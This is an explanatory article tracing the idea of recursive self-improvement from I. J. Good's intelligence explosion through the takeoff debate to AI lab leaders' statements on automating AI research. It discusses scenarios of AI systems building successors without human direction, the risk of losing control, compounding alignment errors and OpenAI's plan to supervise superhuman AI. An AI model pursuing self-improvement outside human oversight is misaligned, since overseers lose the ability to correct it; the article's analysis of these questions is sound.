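# What AI lab leaders have said about automating AI research and recursive self-improvement

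## The idea of self-improving AI and the laboratories' first plans, 1965 to 2023

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system improves AI, and the improved system then makes the next improvement. The idea dates from the 1960s and for decades interested mainly mathematicians, futurists and a few economists. From 2023, the leaders of the companies building the most capable AI systems began to discuss it as something their own laboratories might achieve. The main companies are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded and which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Some of their leaders later named dates for it. They meant quite different things, since "AI that does AI research" can describe a programmer's assistant or a machine that designs its own successor without human direction.

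### Good's argument and seed AI

Histories of the idea usually start with I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine should be able to design a better machine than people could, which could then design a still better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

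I. J. Good thought someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but his argument does not depend on the date. It is weakest on how fast machines would improve, because a machine able to design a better one might take thirty years to do it, or the new machine might be only one per cent better. The argument also starts from a machine that is already better than people at everything, whereas the companies' later statements mostly concern systems that are very good at some research tasks and poor at others.

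Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who became a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, gave the idea a more concrete form. In *Re: seed AI*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (1999) took credit for the term "seed AI" and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. A seed AI could begin well below human level and improve over many rounds of rewriting, although Yudkowsky expected human programmers to do nearly all of the improving in the early stages. He contrasted a seed AI, which would also improve its own ability to make improvements, with human culture, in which knowledge has accumulated faster and faster while human brains have stayed the same.

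### The dispute over takeoff

"Takeoff" is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that it would be fast. He compared an AI that rewrites its own thinking to an investor who reinvests the returns from a bond and gets compound growth, rather than spending them and getting steady growth. He argued that such a loop should either peter out quickly, because improvements stop producing further improvements, or accelerate sharply and "go FOOM". Only a finely balanced law of diminishing returns would hold it to a pace that people could follow, and he thought that balance unlikely. One reader commented on the post that compound growth can happen at any rate, so we can't tell whether takeoff would be fast or slow until somebody estimates the rate. That seems right, and estimating the rate is still most of the problem.

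Yudkowsky's main opponent was Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Their blog posts from late 2008 fill most of Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson asked readers to imagine a company that has a set of tools that improve one another and keeps its improvements secret until it can dominate most industries. He wrote that the engineer Douglas Engelbart had come close to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better tools for building tools, and by 1968 his team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson argued that this was because a useful tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.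 Yudkowsky answered that the outcome depends on how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input, and that Engelbart's loop was too weak in this respect because better software left his engineers with the same brains.

Hanson argued against a *local* explosion, in which one small team and its AI outgrow the rest of the world economy within days or months. He likened this scenario to a super-villain comic book plot and listed fifteen reasons for doubt in a passage from his book *The Age of Em*, reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016). Two of the reasons were that the high-level design of AI systems had mattered only modestly to their performance over sixty years of research, and that progress in algorithms seemed to follow progress in hardware. His arguments do not rule out a broad acceleration across the whole industry.

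Paul Christiano, who researches alignment (how to get AI systems to do what people intend), defended a view of that broader sort in 2018. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At recent growth rates, a doubling takes more than twenty years, so even a slow takeoff would be unlike anything in economic history. Christiano stressed that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger effect on the world *sooner*, because weaker systems already matter a great deal before the strongest ones exist. In his 2021 response, Yudkowsky thought this description was disingenuous.

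In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander explained why the speed of takeoff matters. A slow takeoff lets people test AIs slightly below human level, see how they behave and bring governments on board, but no single actor controls the outcome. A fast one gives little warning. His later post *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023) describes the role of AI research in each case. In a slow takeoff, early coding models speed up AI progress a little, better ones speed it up more, and eventually AI does the vast majority of the work. In a fast takeoff, a single insight might take AI from far below human level to human level or beyond, without a long period in between.

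### Three questions

People have meant different things by self-improving AI. The meanings differ in whether the AI improves its own program or a company's next model, who chooses the work, and whether each round of improvement speeds up the next.

Seed AI was a program that edits itself. Today's language models are mostly billions of numbers set by a training process, and the code around them is comparatively short. In 2008, a reader commenting on *Hard Takeoff* suspected that a working AI would look like this, with a small, already well-optimised program and a vast store of learned coefficients. He thought that rewriting the program would therefore gain little, but that the AI could still build a better successor. The companies now have roughly this kind of successor-building in mind. AI helps to write the training code and run the experiments, the company trains a new model, and the new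 model helps with the one after it.

| | What the AI improves | Who chooses the work | Does each round speed up the next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted research | Usually the company's next model | People | Perhaps, by a little or a lot |
| Full RSI | Its own successor | The AI system | The definition leaves this open |
| Intelligence explosion | Its own successor | The AI system, in Good's account | Yes, enough to leave people far behind |

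When a company's engineers use AI tools to work faster, its research is AI-assisted. This already creates a loop, because a better model helps build the next one. Altman was referring to this loop in 2025 when he described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". Full recursive self-improvement (RSI) requires that people stop directing the work. Even full RSI would not necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion, since improvements could get harder to find faster than the system gets better at finding them.

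### OpenAI's statements in early 2023

In February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) by its chief executive, Sam Altman. The company defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Altman wrote that AGI able to accelerate its own progress "could cause major changes to happen surprisingly quickly". He expected the final stages of the transition to go fast even if it began slowly. He added that "a slower takeoff is easier to make safe" and that AGI developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments.

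Altman gave no date. He did not say whether the AGI would modify itself or help staff build the next model, or who would be in charge of the work. He was definite about the company's policy for the meantime, which was to release successively stronger systems so that institutions could adapt and the company could learn from each one while the stakes were fairly low.

Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared OpenAI's essay to a fine statement on climate change from an imagined ExxonMobil, which promises to do everything environmentalists ask once climate change becomes a real threat but keeps pumping oil until then. His main complaint was that even harmless chatbots "burn timeline", meaning that they use up the time left for alignment research. A year earlier, the forecasting site Metaculus had predicted superintelligence in around 2043, which gave alignment researchers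 twenty years. After a burst of progress that OpenAI had helped to cause, the forecast moved to 2031, which left them eight. Alexander suspected that the forecast had moved too far. He also argued that OpenAI was not being gradual. A gradual developer would release one system, wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could, and then release another. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February 2023 and planned to announce GPT-4 within months.

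Alexander then made the best case he could for OpenAI, though he admitted that he was guessing at its reasoning. If the more careful developers are two years ahead, he argued, they can choose when to use that lead for safety research. Two extra years of research would be more useful when AIs are nearly dangerous than when the worst they do is produce offensive language, so the developers should keep going now and slow down later. A frightening but limited accident, if it came early enough, might also leave governments time to respond.

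His remaining argument, the one most relevant to self-improvement, is that fast research today could mean a slower takeoff later. If people have already found the easy gains in algorithms, a slightly superhuman AI can get much smarter only with far more computing power, which is slow to assemble and hard to hide. Otherwise, the AI might find those gains itself and improve quickly on the hardware it already has. Others tried to state the strongest form of this position in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, and thought it was better than they had expected.

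Alexander was not persuaded. Leads in AI had not lasted, and several rivals had language models comparable to OpenAI's within months. The alignment researchers he spoke to were already fully occupied with existing systems. The plan also required companies that were racing in 2023 to start behaving responsibly once the stakes rose. The argument from computing power is further weakened because companies in a race have every reason to buy computing power faster as well. Still, Alexander welcomed the essay's commitments, such as outside audits before new releases, and wanted people to hold OpenAI to them.

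In May 2023 Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever went further on policy in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They proposed an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year, which would limit the speed of takeoff. They thought stopping development altogether would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. They did not discuss AI that does AI research.

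### The Superalignment plan

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), published on 5 July, was the first of these documents to make building an AI researcher an explicit goal. It announced a team under Sutskever and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment, with four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. *AISN 14*, an AI safety newsletter, described the team as the largest single commitment to alignment by any leading laboratory or government.

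The problem was how to supervise AI systems whose answers people could no longer judge. The standard method of the time, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fails in that case because it trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. OpenAI proposed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on vast amounts of computing power to work on the rest of the problem. To make sure the automated researcher was trustworthy, the team would use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, search automatically for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings, and train some misaligned models on purpose to see whether its methods caught them.

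Later that month, in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Leike described handing AI one type of task after another, rather than replacing one employee at a time (Filan, 2023, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*). He wanted AI to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks. If people still did one task in a hundred, and the other ninety-nine took none of their time, the same staff could do a hundred times as much research. Leike expected the field at large to automate the running of experiments, while his team would automate vaguer work, such as deciding which experiments would improve oversight. The first automated researcher would work out how to align the next version of itself, rather than tackle superintelligence straight away. That next version would then have more brainpower to put into aligning the one after it.

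This plan applied recursive self-improvement to safety. AI would do nearly all of the work of improving a successor model, with people still involved at the highest level. Leike thought a fast takeoff was reasonably likely, and that automated researchers able to do thousands of years' worth of work every week would be a good way to keep up with one.

Much depended on whether people could tell good alignment research from bad. Leike said that judging research is easier than producing it, and that an AI critic makes judging easier still, for instance by pointing out a bug that a person missed. He proposed to test this by planting flaws in good answers and measuring how often people with AI help found them. Filan worried that the process might end up producing critiques that merely sound good to people. Leike agreed that this was one of the main questions the team had to answer.

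Filan also asked whether an AI clever enough to do alignment research would already be dangerous, and Leike raised the possibility that it could be used to make AI more capable instead. Leike replied that large training runs take months, during which alignment work would continue, and that if both fields gained equally from automation, alignment would benefit more because it was so much smaller. Equal gains are a large assumption, because automated researchers need computing power and a company decides how much each field gets.

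OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it. Sutskever and Leike had just resigned, and the company reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people. Citing half a dozen people familiar with the work, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received anything close to the promised share. Managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. One source said nobody had told the team whether the 20% meant a fifth every year, 5% a year for four years, or a little at first and most of it at the end. The team published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but the same source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

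All of those sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. But Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Alexander had warned that a commitment to safety could give way like this while a company was still racing, though this is one pledge at one company. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI had to keep raising its safety work to match each new model. The approach they described relied much more on testing the models then in development than on working out in theory how to make later ones safe.

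## Amodei's "country of geniuses" and Google DeepMind's statements, 2024 to 2026

In October 2024, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay about what AI could do for the world if everything went well. The essay is mostly about curing disease and mentions self-improvement only in one footnote. By January 2026, Amodei was giving self-improvement as a main reason to expect very capable AI soon.

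### What Amodei meant by powerful AI

Amodei finds "AGI" imprecise and prefers "powerful AI". He defined it by six properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It could prove unsolved theorems or write difficult software from scratch.
- It can use everything that a person working remotely can use, such as text, video, a mouse and keyboard and the internet, and it does so more skilfully than the most capable people.
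- It can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and work on it alone, asking for clarification when necessary, as a smart employee would.
- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular jobs.

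Amodei summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A million copies working at ten times human speed would do as much thinking in a day as ten million people, and five million copies at a hundred times human speed would do as much as 500 million. He based the speeds on the AI of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about twenty. These figures are upper limits because, as Amodei pointed out, the copies would often have to wait for software or for something in the physical world. Copies of one model might also share the same blind spots.

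To estimate what such a country could achieve, Amodei borrowed an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and more pilots don't help once it has run out of planes. He proposed considering the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a task and what else the task needs.

Amodei listed five things that might limit what intelligence can achieve. The outside world moves at its own speed, since cells take time to grow and many experiments must be run in sequence. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have plenty of ideas but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than is possible now. People set limits through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials. Physical laws set others,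 for example on how many transistors fit on a chip. He expected intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time, but not around physical laws.

Amodei thought that about one major discovery a year, such as CRISPR gene editing, arguably drives more than half of all progress in biology, and that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. This led to his best-known prediction, a "compressed 21st century", in which biology and medicine make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He was very sceptical that the two fields could make a century's progress in one year. He also rejected an instant "Singularity", in which superior intelligence builds on itself and solves nearly everything within seconds or days.

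Amodei wrote in the tenth footnote that powerful AI would probably help to create still more powerful AI, but that the effect "will be smaller than you might imagine" because the returns to intelligence diminish. He also wrote that AI will keep getting smarter quickly. The limits he had in mind were on what the extra intelligence could do for the rest of science. On this view, something like I. J. Good's intelligence explosion could happen, and cancer researchers would still have to wait for their cells to grow.

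Amodei did not work through how his five factors apply to AI research. Some of them fit poorly, since AI experiments run on computers rather than on cells or patients. These experiments still need chips, electricity and long training runs.

### From a footnote to a forecast

In January 2025, Amodei used self-improvement as part of an argument for US controls on selling advanced chips to China. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released a model that came close to the best American ones on some tasks at a lower cost, which raised doubts about the controls. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that the controls now mattered even more. He expected AI smarter than almost everyone at almost everything to need millions of chips and most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get the chips, he argued, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least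 for a while. He then raised "at least the possibility" that, because AI can eventually help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

Amodei had already used the words "durable advantage" in *Machines of Loving Grace*. There, a coalition of democracies would win over other countries by combining military superiority with an offer to share AI's benefits, and he did not mention self-improvement. His argument in the DeepSeek essay also requires that the leader's improvements stay with the leader. Yet he predicted in the same essay that American and Chinese laboratories would both soon adopt DeepSeek's efficiency improvements. If ideas spread that fast, an AI that invents better ones gives its owner only a short lead unless the owner keeps them secret or has far more chips to use them on, and Amodei was relying on the advantage in chips.

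The same essay describes how AI companies constantly find ways to get the same performance from less computing power, which is work that an automated researcher would add to. Amodei guessed that these improvements made training about four times more efficient each year, and said that companies spend the savings on training smarter models.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist and co-founder, told the *Guardian* in December 2025 that people would have to decide, probably between 2027 and 2030, whether to let AI systems train their own successors. He thought doing so could set off a beneficial intelligence explosion or be the moment when people lost control, and called it in some ways the "ultimate risk".

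A month later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei described this feedback loop as already under way. He extrapolated from a decade of steady improvement and concluded that AI would be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. He wrote that this probably underestimated the pace, because AI was writing much of Anthropic's code and so speeding up work on the next models. The loop might be only one or two years from the point where "the current generation of AI autonomously builds the next". That is full RSI or very close to it, and he had written nothing so definite in 2024. He gave powerful AI "a decent chance" of arriving within one or two years. For the sake of argument, he asked readers to imagine 50 million geniuses appearing in about 2027, able to take ten actions for every one taken by the rest of the world.

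Amodei had better evidence for a loop than for its timing. That month Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI did 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its own AI. But Amodei warned in a footnote that writing all of the code is very different from doing all of a software engineer's job, which includes testing and managing computing systems. A researcher also has to decide what is worth building. The 90% figure is good evidence that AI assists research, but little evidence of how soon AI could do it without people. For the timing, Amodei offered mainly his own sense of the pace from inside the company.

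### Clark's 60%

In *Import AI 455*, a May 2026 issue of his newsletter, Jack Clark (2026), another Anthropic founder, gave a "60%+" chance that AI research and development with no human involvement would happen by the end of 2028. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported this in the same week as a forecast of a model "fully training its successor". Clark's own wording was a little weaker. He meant a system powerful enough that it "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", whether or not any company chose to use it that way. Near the end of the essay, he put the chance at about 60% and specified a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. He gave 30% for 2027 and did not expect it in 2026, though he thought a smaller model might train its successor within a year or two.

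Clark based the forecast on public results, including some from tests that are quite close to the work of an AI laboratory. In one that Anthropic runs, a model has to make the training code for a small language model run as fast as possible. A human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a 2.9-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged 52-fold in April 2026. PostTrainBench covers a broader task with many more possible approaches, in which an AI system has to improve a small open model's score on a particular benchmark by training it further. In April 2026 the best systems scored 25% to 28%, about half the 51% scored by versions that the developers' own staff had trained.

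From this and similar evidence, Clark concluded that AI could automate large parts of AI engineering, "perhaps the entirety". He was less sure about research. He did not think AI could yet invent radical new ideas, but he doubted it needed to. In his account, the field mostly advances when people enlarge a working system, see what breaks and fix it. An uncreative AI could do that too, though progress would be slower than with new insights. He put the chance for 2027 at only 30% because he thought some creativity was still necessary.

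Clark called his view "reluctant" because the implications were so large and he was not sure that society was ready for them. One danger he listed was that alignment errors could compound. He calculated that if a method of aligning each new model is 99.9% accurate, accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and to roughly 60% after 500. This assumes that nobody corrects the errors, which becomes more plausible once people are no longer involved.

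Anthropic published its own data in a June 2026 report, *When AI builds itself*. In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that the industry had not yet achieved full recursive self-improvement. People still selected the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

### Wolf's reply

Thomas Wolf, who co-founded Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable AI models, had raised the problem of creativity in March 2025. In *The Einstein AI model* he predicted that current methods would produce "a country of yes-men on servers". He wrote that he had been a straight-A student who could guess what examiners would ask, but found as a doctoral student that he was a mediocre researcher, because he could not come up with anything that wasn't already in a book. Wolf thought AI developers were training and testing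 models to do well in exams. The hardest AI exams of the time consisted of questions with known answers, whereas a scientific revolution usually begins with someone asking whether the textbooks are wrong.

Wolf and Amodei drew opposite lessons from CRISPR. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind it since the 1980s but took about 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Amodei took the delay as a sign that smarter researchers who are better at making connections could make hundreds more such discoveries. Wolf thought researchers had lacked the willingness to question what everyone believed, and that a model trained to give expected answers would not acquire it by getting smarter. They agreed that rare discoveries of this kind account for most scientific progress.

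Part of Wolf's case is out of date. He wrote that language models had not produced any new knowledge by connecting previously unrelated facts. A year later, Clark could cite a team of mathematicians who had used a Google Gemini model on about 700 problems associated with Paul Erdős. They got 13 solutions and considered one of them mildly interesting. AI has gone much further in mathematics since then.

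Wolf had already predicted in a postscript that AI would soon find at least one proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians. He said this would not meet his standard, because someone else would have posed the question. To match Einstein, he argued, an AI would have to do something like invent the game of Go, which is harder than playing it brilliantly. He repeated the comparison in June 2025, according to Fortune (2025). By that standard, even solving a famous conjecture doesn't count. But he had also dismissed everything apart from paradigm shifts as "mostly noise", which looks like a mistake, because many important questions remain unanswered and an AI that only answers questions could resolve a lot of them.

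His objection is also weaker for AI research than for physics, because much of the work at an AI company starts from a question everyone already knows, such as how to train the same model for less money.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind announced a system for answering questions of this type in May 2025. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to improve computer programs, and it works in a loop:

1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts to improve and writes an automatic test that gives any version a score.
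2. AlphaEvolve shows Gemini some earlier versions with their scores, and Gemini proposes changes to the code.
3. The system runs each new version, and the test scores it.
4. A database keeps promising versions, and the best of them seed the next round.

The method works even if most of Gemini's proposals are bad, because those that score poorly on the test are dropped. It improves the program without changing the Gemini models themselves.

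Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. It said the system had also made a piece of code for multiplying large matrices 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Outside AI engineering, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than in the method mathematicians had used since 1969.

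The 1% saving in training time is a small but real example of a model helping to train its successors. The matrix code probably took only about a twentieth of the training time, so even a large improvement to it could not shorten training much. If Amodei's guess of a fourfold efficiency gain each year is roughly right, ordinary progress delivers another 1% in less than three days. Savings of 0.7% and 1% are worth a lot of money to a company of Google's size, but they would not noticeably change the pace of AI research. AlphaEvolve's technical report called the gains moderate and said that each round of improving the system itself took months.

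AlphaEvolve also falls short of full RSI because people decided what to improve, wrote the tests and applied the results. It needs problems whose answers a computer can score automatically. Clark made the same point about AI that writes low-level code for chips, which is unusually easy to check. A new training idea is far harder to score, because finding out whether it works in a much larger model may require training that model.

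### Google DeepMind's leaders

Before late 2026, Google DeepMind's founders said less about self-improvement than their rivals did. Co-founder Shane Legg was best known in this area for his long-standing forecast of even odds that AGI would arrive by 2028. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper the laboratory published in April 2025 with Legg among its thirty authors, described it as plausible that AI systems would automate research, that this would produce more and better AI systems, and that the process could become a runaway loop. It warned that people might then have very little time to notice a safety problem and respond. The paper set no date, and with thirty authors it is only a rough guide to Legg's own view.

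Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, discussed the self-improvement loop with Amodei at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026. According to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026), Amodei stood by his prediction that AI would reach the level of Nobel laureates by 2026 or 2027, driven by AI that writes code and does research. Hassabis gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by the end of the decade. According to a transcript in the newsletter A Letter a Day, he said it remained to be seen whether the self-improvement loop "that we're all working on" could close "without a human in the loop".

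Hassabis had two reasons. First, checking an AI's prediction about chemistry or physics may require a slow experiment, which was also one of Amodei's limiting factors. Second, AI still could not come up with a good question or hypothesis, which Hassabis considered much harder than solving an existing problem. The second reason is close to Wolf's objection, but Hassabis expected AI to overcome this limitation and thought perhaps one or two ingredients were missing.

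Clark described Google DeepMind as "the most circumspect of the big three", though he noted that it too wanted to automate alignment research once that became feasible. The description fits Hassabis and Legg, but they differed from the other labs' leaders mostly on timing and on how much work people would still have to do. Hassabis said openly that his laboratory was working on the same self-improvement loop.

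Google DeepMind's tone had changed by 29 November 2026, when the *Financial Times* published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, who by then led the laboratory. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's progress and its faster releases, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term referred to fairly modest, AI-assisted research. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) described AI systems that help researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the improvement loop ran on its own, and he said that people would continue to oversee it.

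Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but this is weak evidence of faster research, because a company can develop related models together and choose when to release each one. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that AI agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next versions of Gemini. This may matter more than the releases, because computing power is scarce in every AI laboratory and whoever allocates it has some say in which experiments happen, a choice that people had made in AlphaEvolve's case.

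## Altman's targets for an AI research intern and an AI researcher, 2025 to 2026

In 2023, Altman wrote that AGI might accelerate its own progress, but he did not explain how. He was more specific in *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay on his personal blog. He used the phrase "larval version of recursive self-improvement" for AI-assisted research done with the tools people already had. He distinguished this from an AI system that rewrites its own code with no human involvement, an idea close to Yudkowsky's seed AI.

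The larva metaphor suggests that AI-assisted research will in time become full RSI, but Altman gave no real argument for that. He correctly pointed out that progress would be very different if AI could do ten years of research in a year or a month, but this doesn't show whether it can. The only figure he offered came from some scientists who reported being two or three times as productive with AI. That was their own impression, and it was not specific to AI research.

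Altman named two other loops that might reinforce this one. In the first, which he thought had already started, AI brings in money that pays for more data centres, which run more powerful AI. In the second, which was still hypothetical, people might have to build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, but those robots could then mine the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories needed to make more robots, chip plants and data centres. Both loops matter for self-improvement because an AI with good ideas about AI still needs chips to test them.

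Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started", but he expected it to feel manageable. He described progress as one smooth curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. In 2023 he had stressed that the last stages could go fast even after a slow start. The two views are compatible because a smooth exponential curve can still be very steep.

### The October 2025 livestream

Four months later, on 28 October, OpenAI (2025) held a livestream to present its new corporate structure. In it, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, gave dates for what they called internal goals.

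Pachocki measured progress by how long a person would need for the tasks that models could do. He put the figure at about five hours for the models of the time, citing the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest in which they had matched the best competitors. He expected the figure to keep rising quickly, partly because models could use far more computing power on each problem. He thought it would be reasonable to use entire data centres for something as important as a scientific breakthrough. The contest was a rather favourable test for the models, because its problems are clearly stated and a computer can score the answers.

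He then said OpenAI planned to have, by September 2026, AI research interns that could "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by using a lot of computing power. By March 2028 it wanted a system "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects", which he also called a fully automated AI researcher.

In a post on X the next day, Altman wrote that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and that a "true" automated AI researcher would follow by March 2028. He warned that OpenAI "may totally fail at this goal" but thought the public should know about it because the potential impact was so large. In the livestream, he had said that the company had set goals before and "missed them miserably".

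During the livestream, someone asked when AGI would arrive. Pachocki said people would probably look back on these years as a transition, with no single moment when it happened. Altman said the term had become "hugely overloaded". He thought it was more useful to aim for an automated AI researcher by a certain date, "and define what that means", than to look for a definition of AGI that satisfied everyone.

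This was a sensible move, since people can at least inspect a research system's work. But neither man listed the tasks the intern would have to complete or said how often it would have to succeed. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* guessed that it would be a version of ChatGPT that read and compared papers for the general public, whereas Pachocki had been talking about OpenAI's own researchers.

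Nine days after the livestream, OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that systems able to beat the smartest people in some intellectual competitions "seem more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%". The figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not explain what it was a percentage of, and the last 20% might be the hardest part. OpenAI admitted in the same sentence that the systems were uneven and had serious weaknesses. It also wrote that AI could do software tasks that take a person "more than an hour", a much more cautious description than Pachocki's five hours. More concretely, it suggested that the whole field might need to slow down and study its systems as they approached recursive self-improvement.

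In an interview with MIT Technology Review published in March 2026, Pachocki described the intern as a system to which you could delegate tasks "that would take a person a few days" (Heaven, 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*). The much more ambitious 2028 system would consist of many agents, and Pachocki pictured it as "a whole research lab in a data center".

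### A change of wording in June 2026

On 8 June 2026 OpenAI described its hopes for 2028 in weaker terms. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that by March 2028 they "may have a significant fraction of our research being done by AI systems", working "in tandem" with OpenAI's researchers. They added that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", because it would be unfulfilling and dangerous. They wrote that people would have a long-term role in deciding what is worth doing, and called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when safety work needed time to catch up.

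The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* interpreted this as a retreat from fully autonomous AI research by 2028, and left open whether the reasons were technical or social. The wording gives this reading some support, since "may have a significant fraction" is a weaker commitment than a fully automated researcher, and "in tandem" is weaker than "autonomously".

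Still, OpenAI's October statement was about what a system would be able to do, while its June statement was about how much of the company's research AI would be doing. An AI might be able to run a large project alone while people still did most of the research, perhaps because they wanted to stay in control or because the AI was too expensive. The October target was also a little weaker than some reports suggested. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* described a researcher capable of running independent research projects. Pachocki had said that the system would deliver projects autonomously, but not that it would choose them.

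In June, Altman and Pachocki still listed an automated AI researcher first among OpenAI's three main goals, and they expected AI research done by AI to determine the pace of progress "within the next few years". In September, OpenAI restated the March 2028 date for the automated researcher and reported "strong progress" towards it. The company also specified that the researcher would work under human supervision, which meant less autonomy than it had seemed to promise.

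### The announcement of 6 September 2026

By July, Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, had told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6, then the company's latest announced model, over a human research intern for most tasks. This is one employee's preference, and companies also take on interns to train them.

In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI officially claimed that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defined this as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

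Most of the evidence concerned coding agents, which are AI systems that write code, run it and fix what goes wrong. At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used them only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference (running a trained model) a day, and one at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. OpenAI calculated these amounts at the prices it charges outside developers, not at its own costs. "Researcher" here covers everyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

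OpenAI also compared the agents' running time with its staff's working time. Until June, the agents ran for fewer hours in total than the staff worked. By mid-August, they were running 3.1 eight-hour "agent-workdays" for every human workday.

*OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) explains that 3.1 agent-workdays are 24.8 hours of running time for every eight hours that a person works, and that many agents can run at once. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) opens by describing the figure as more than three days of research output for every human workday, which is an easy misreading. If a researcher sets four agents to work on the same bug for two hours and three of them fail, that counts as one agent-workday for a single repaired bug. The figure could also understate what agents do, since an agent might finish in ten minutes something that would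 take a person all afternoon. It measures how heavily OpenAI's researchers use agents, but is weak evidence of how much research gets done as a result.

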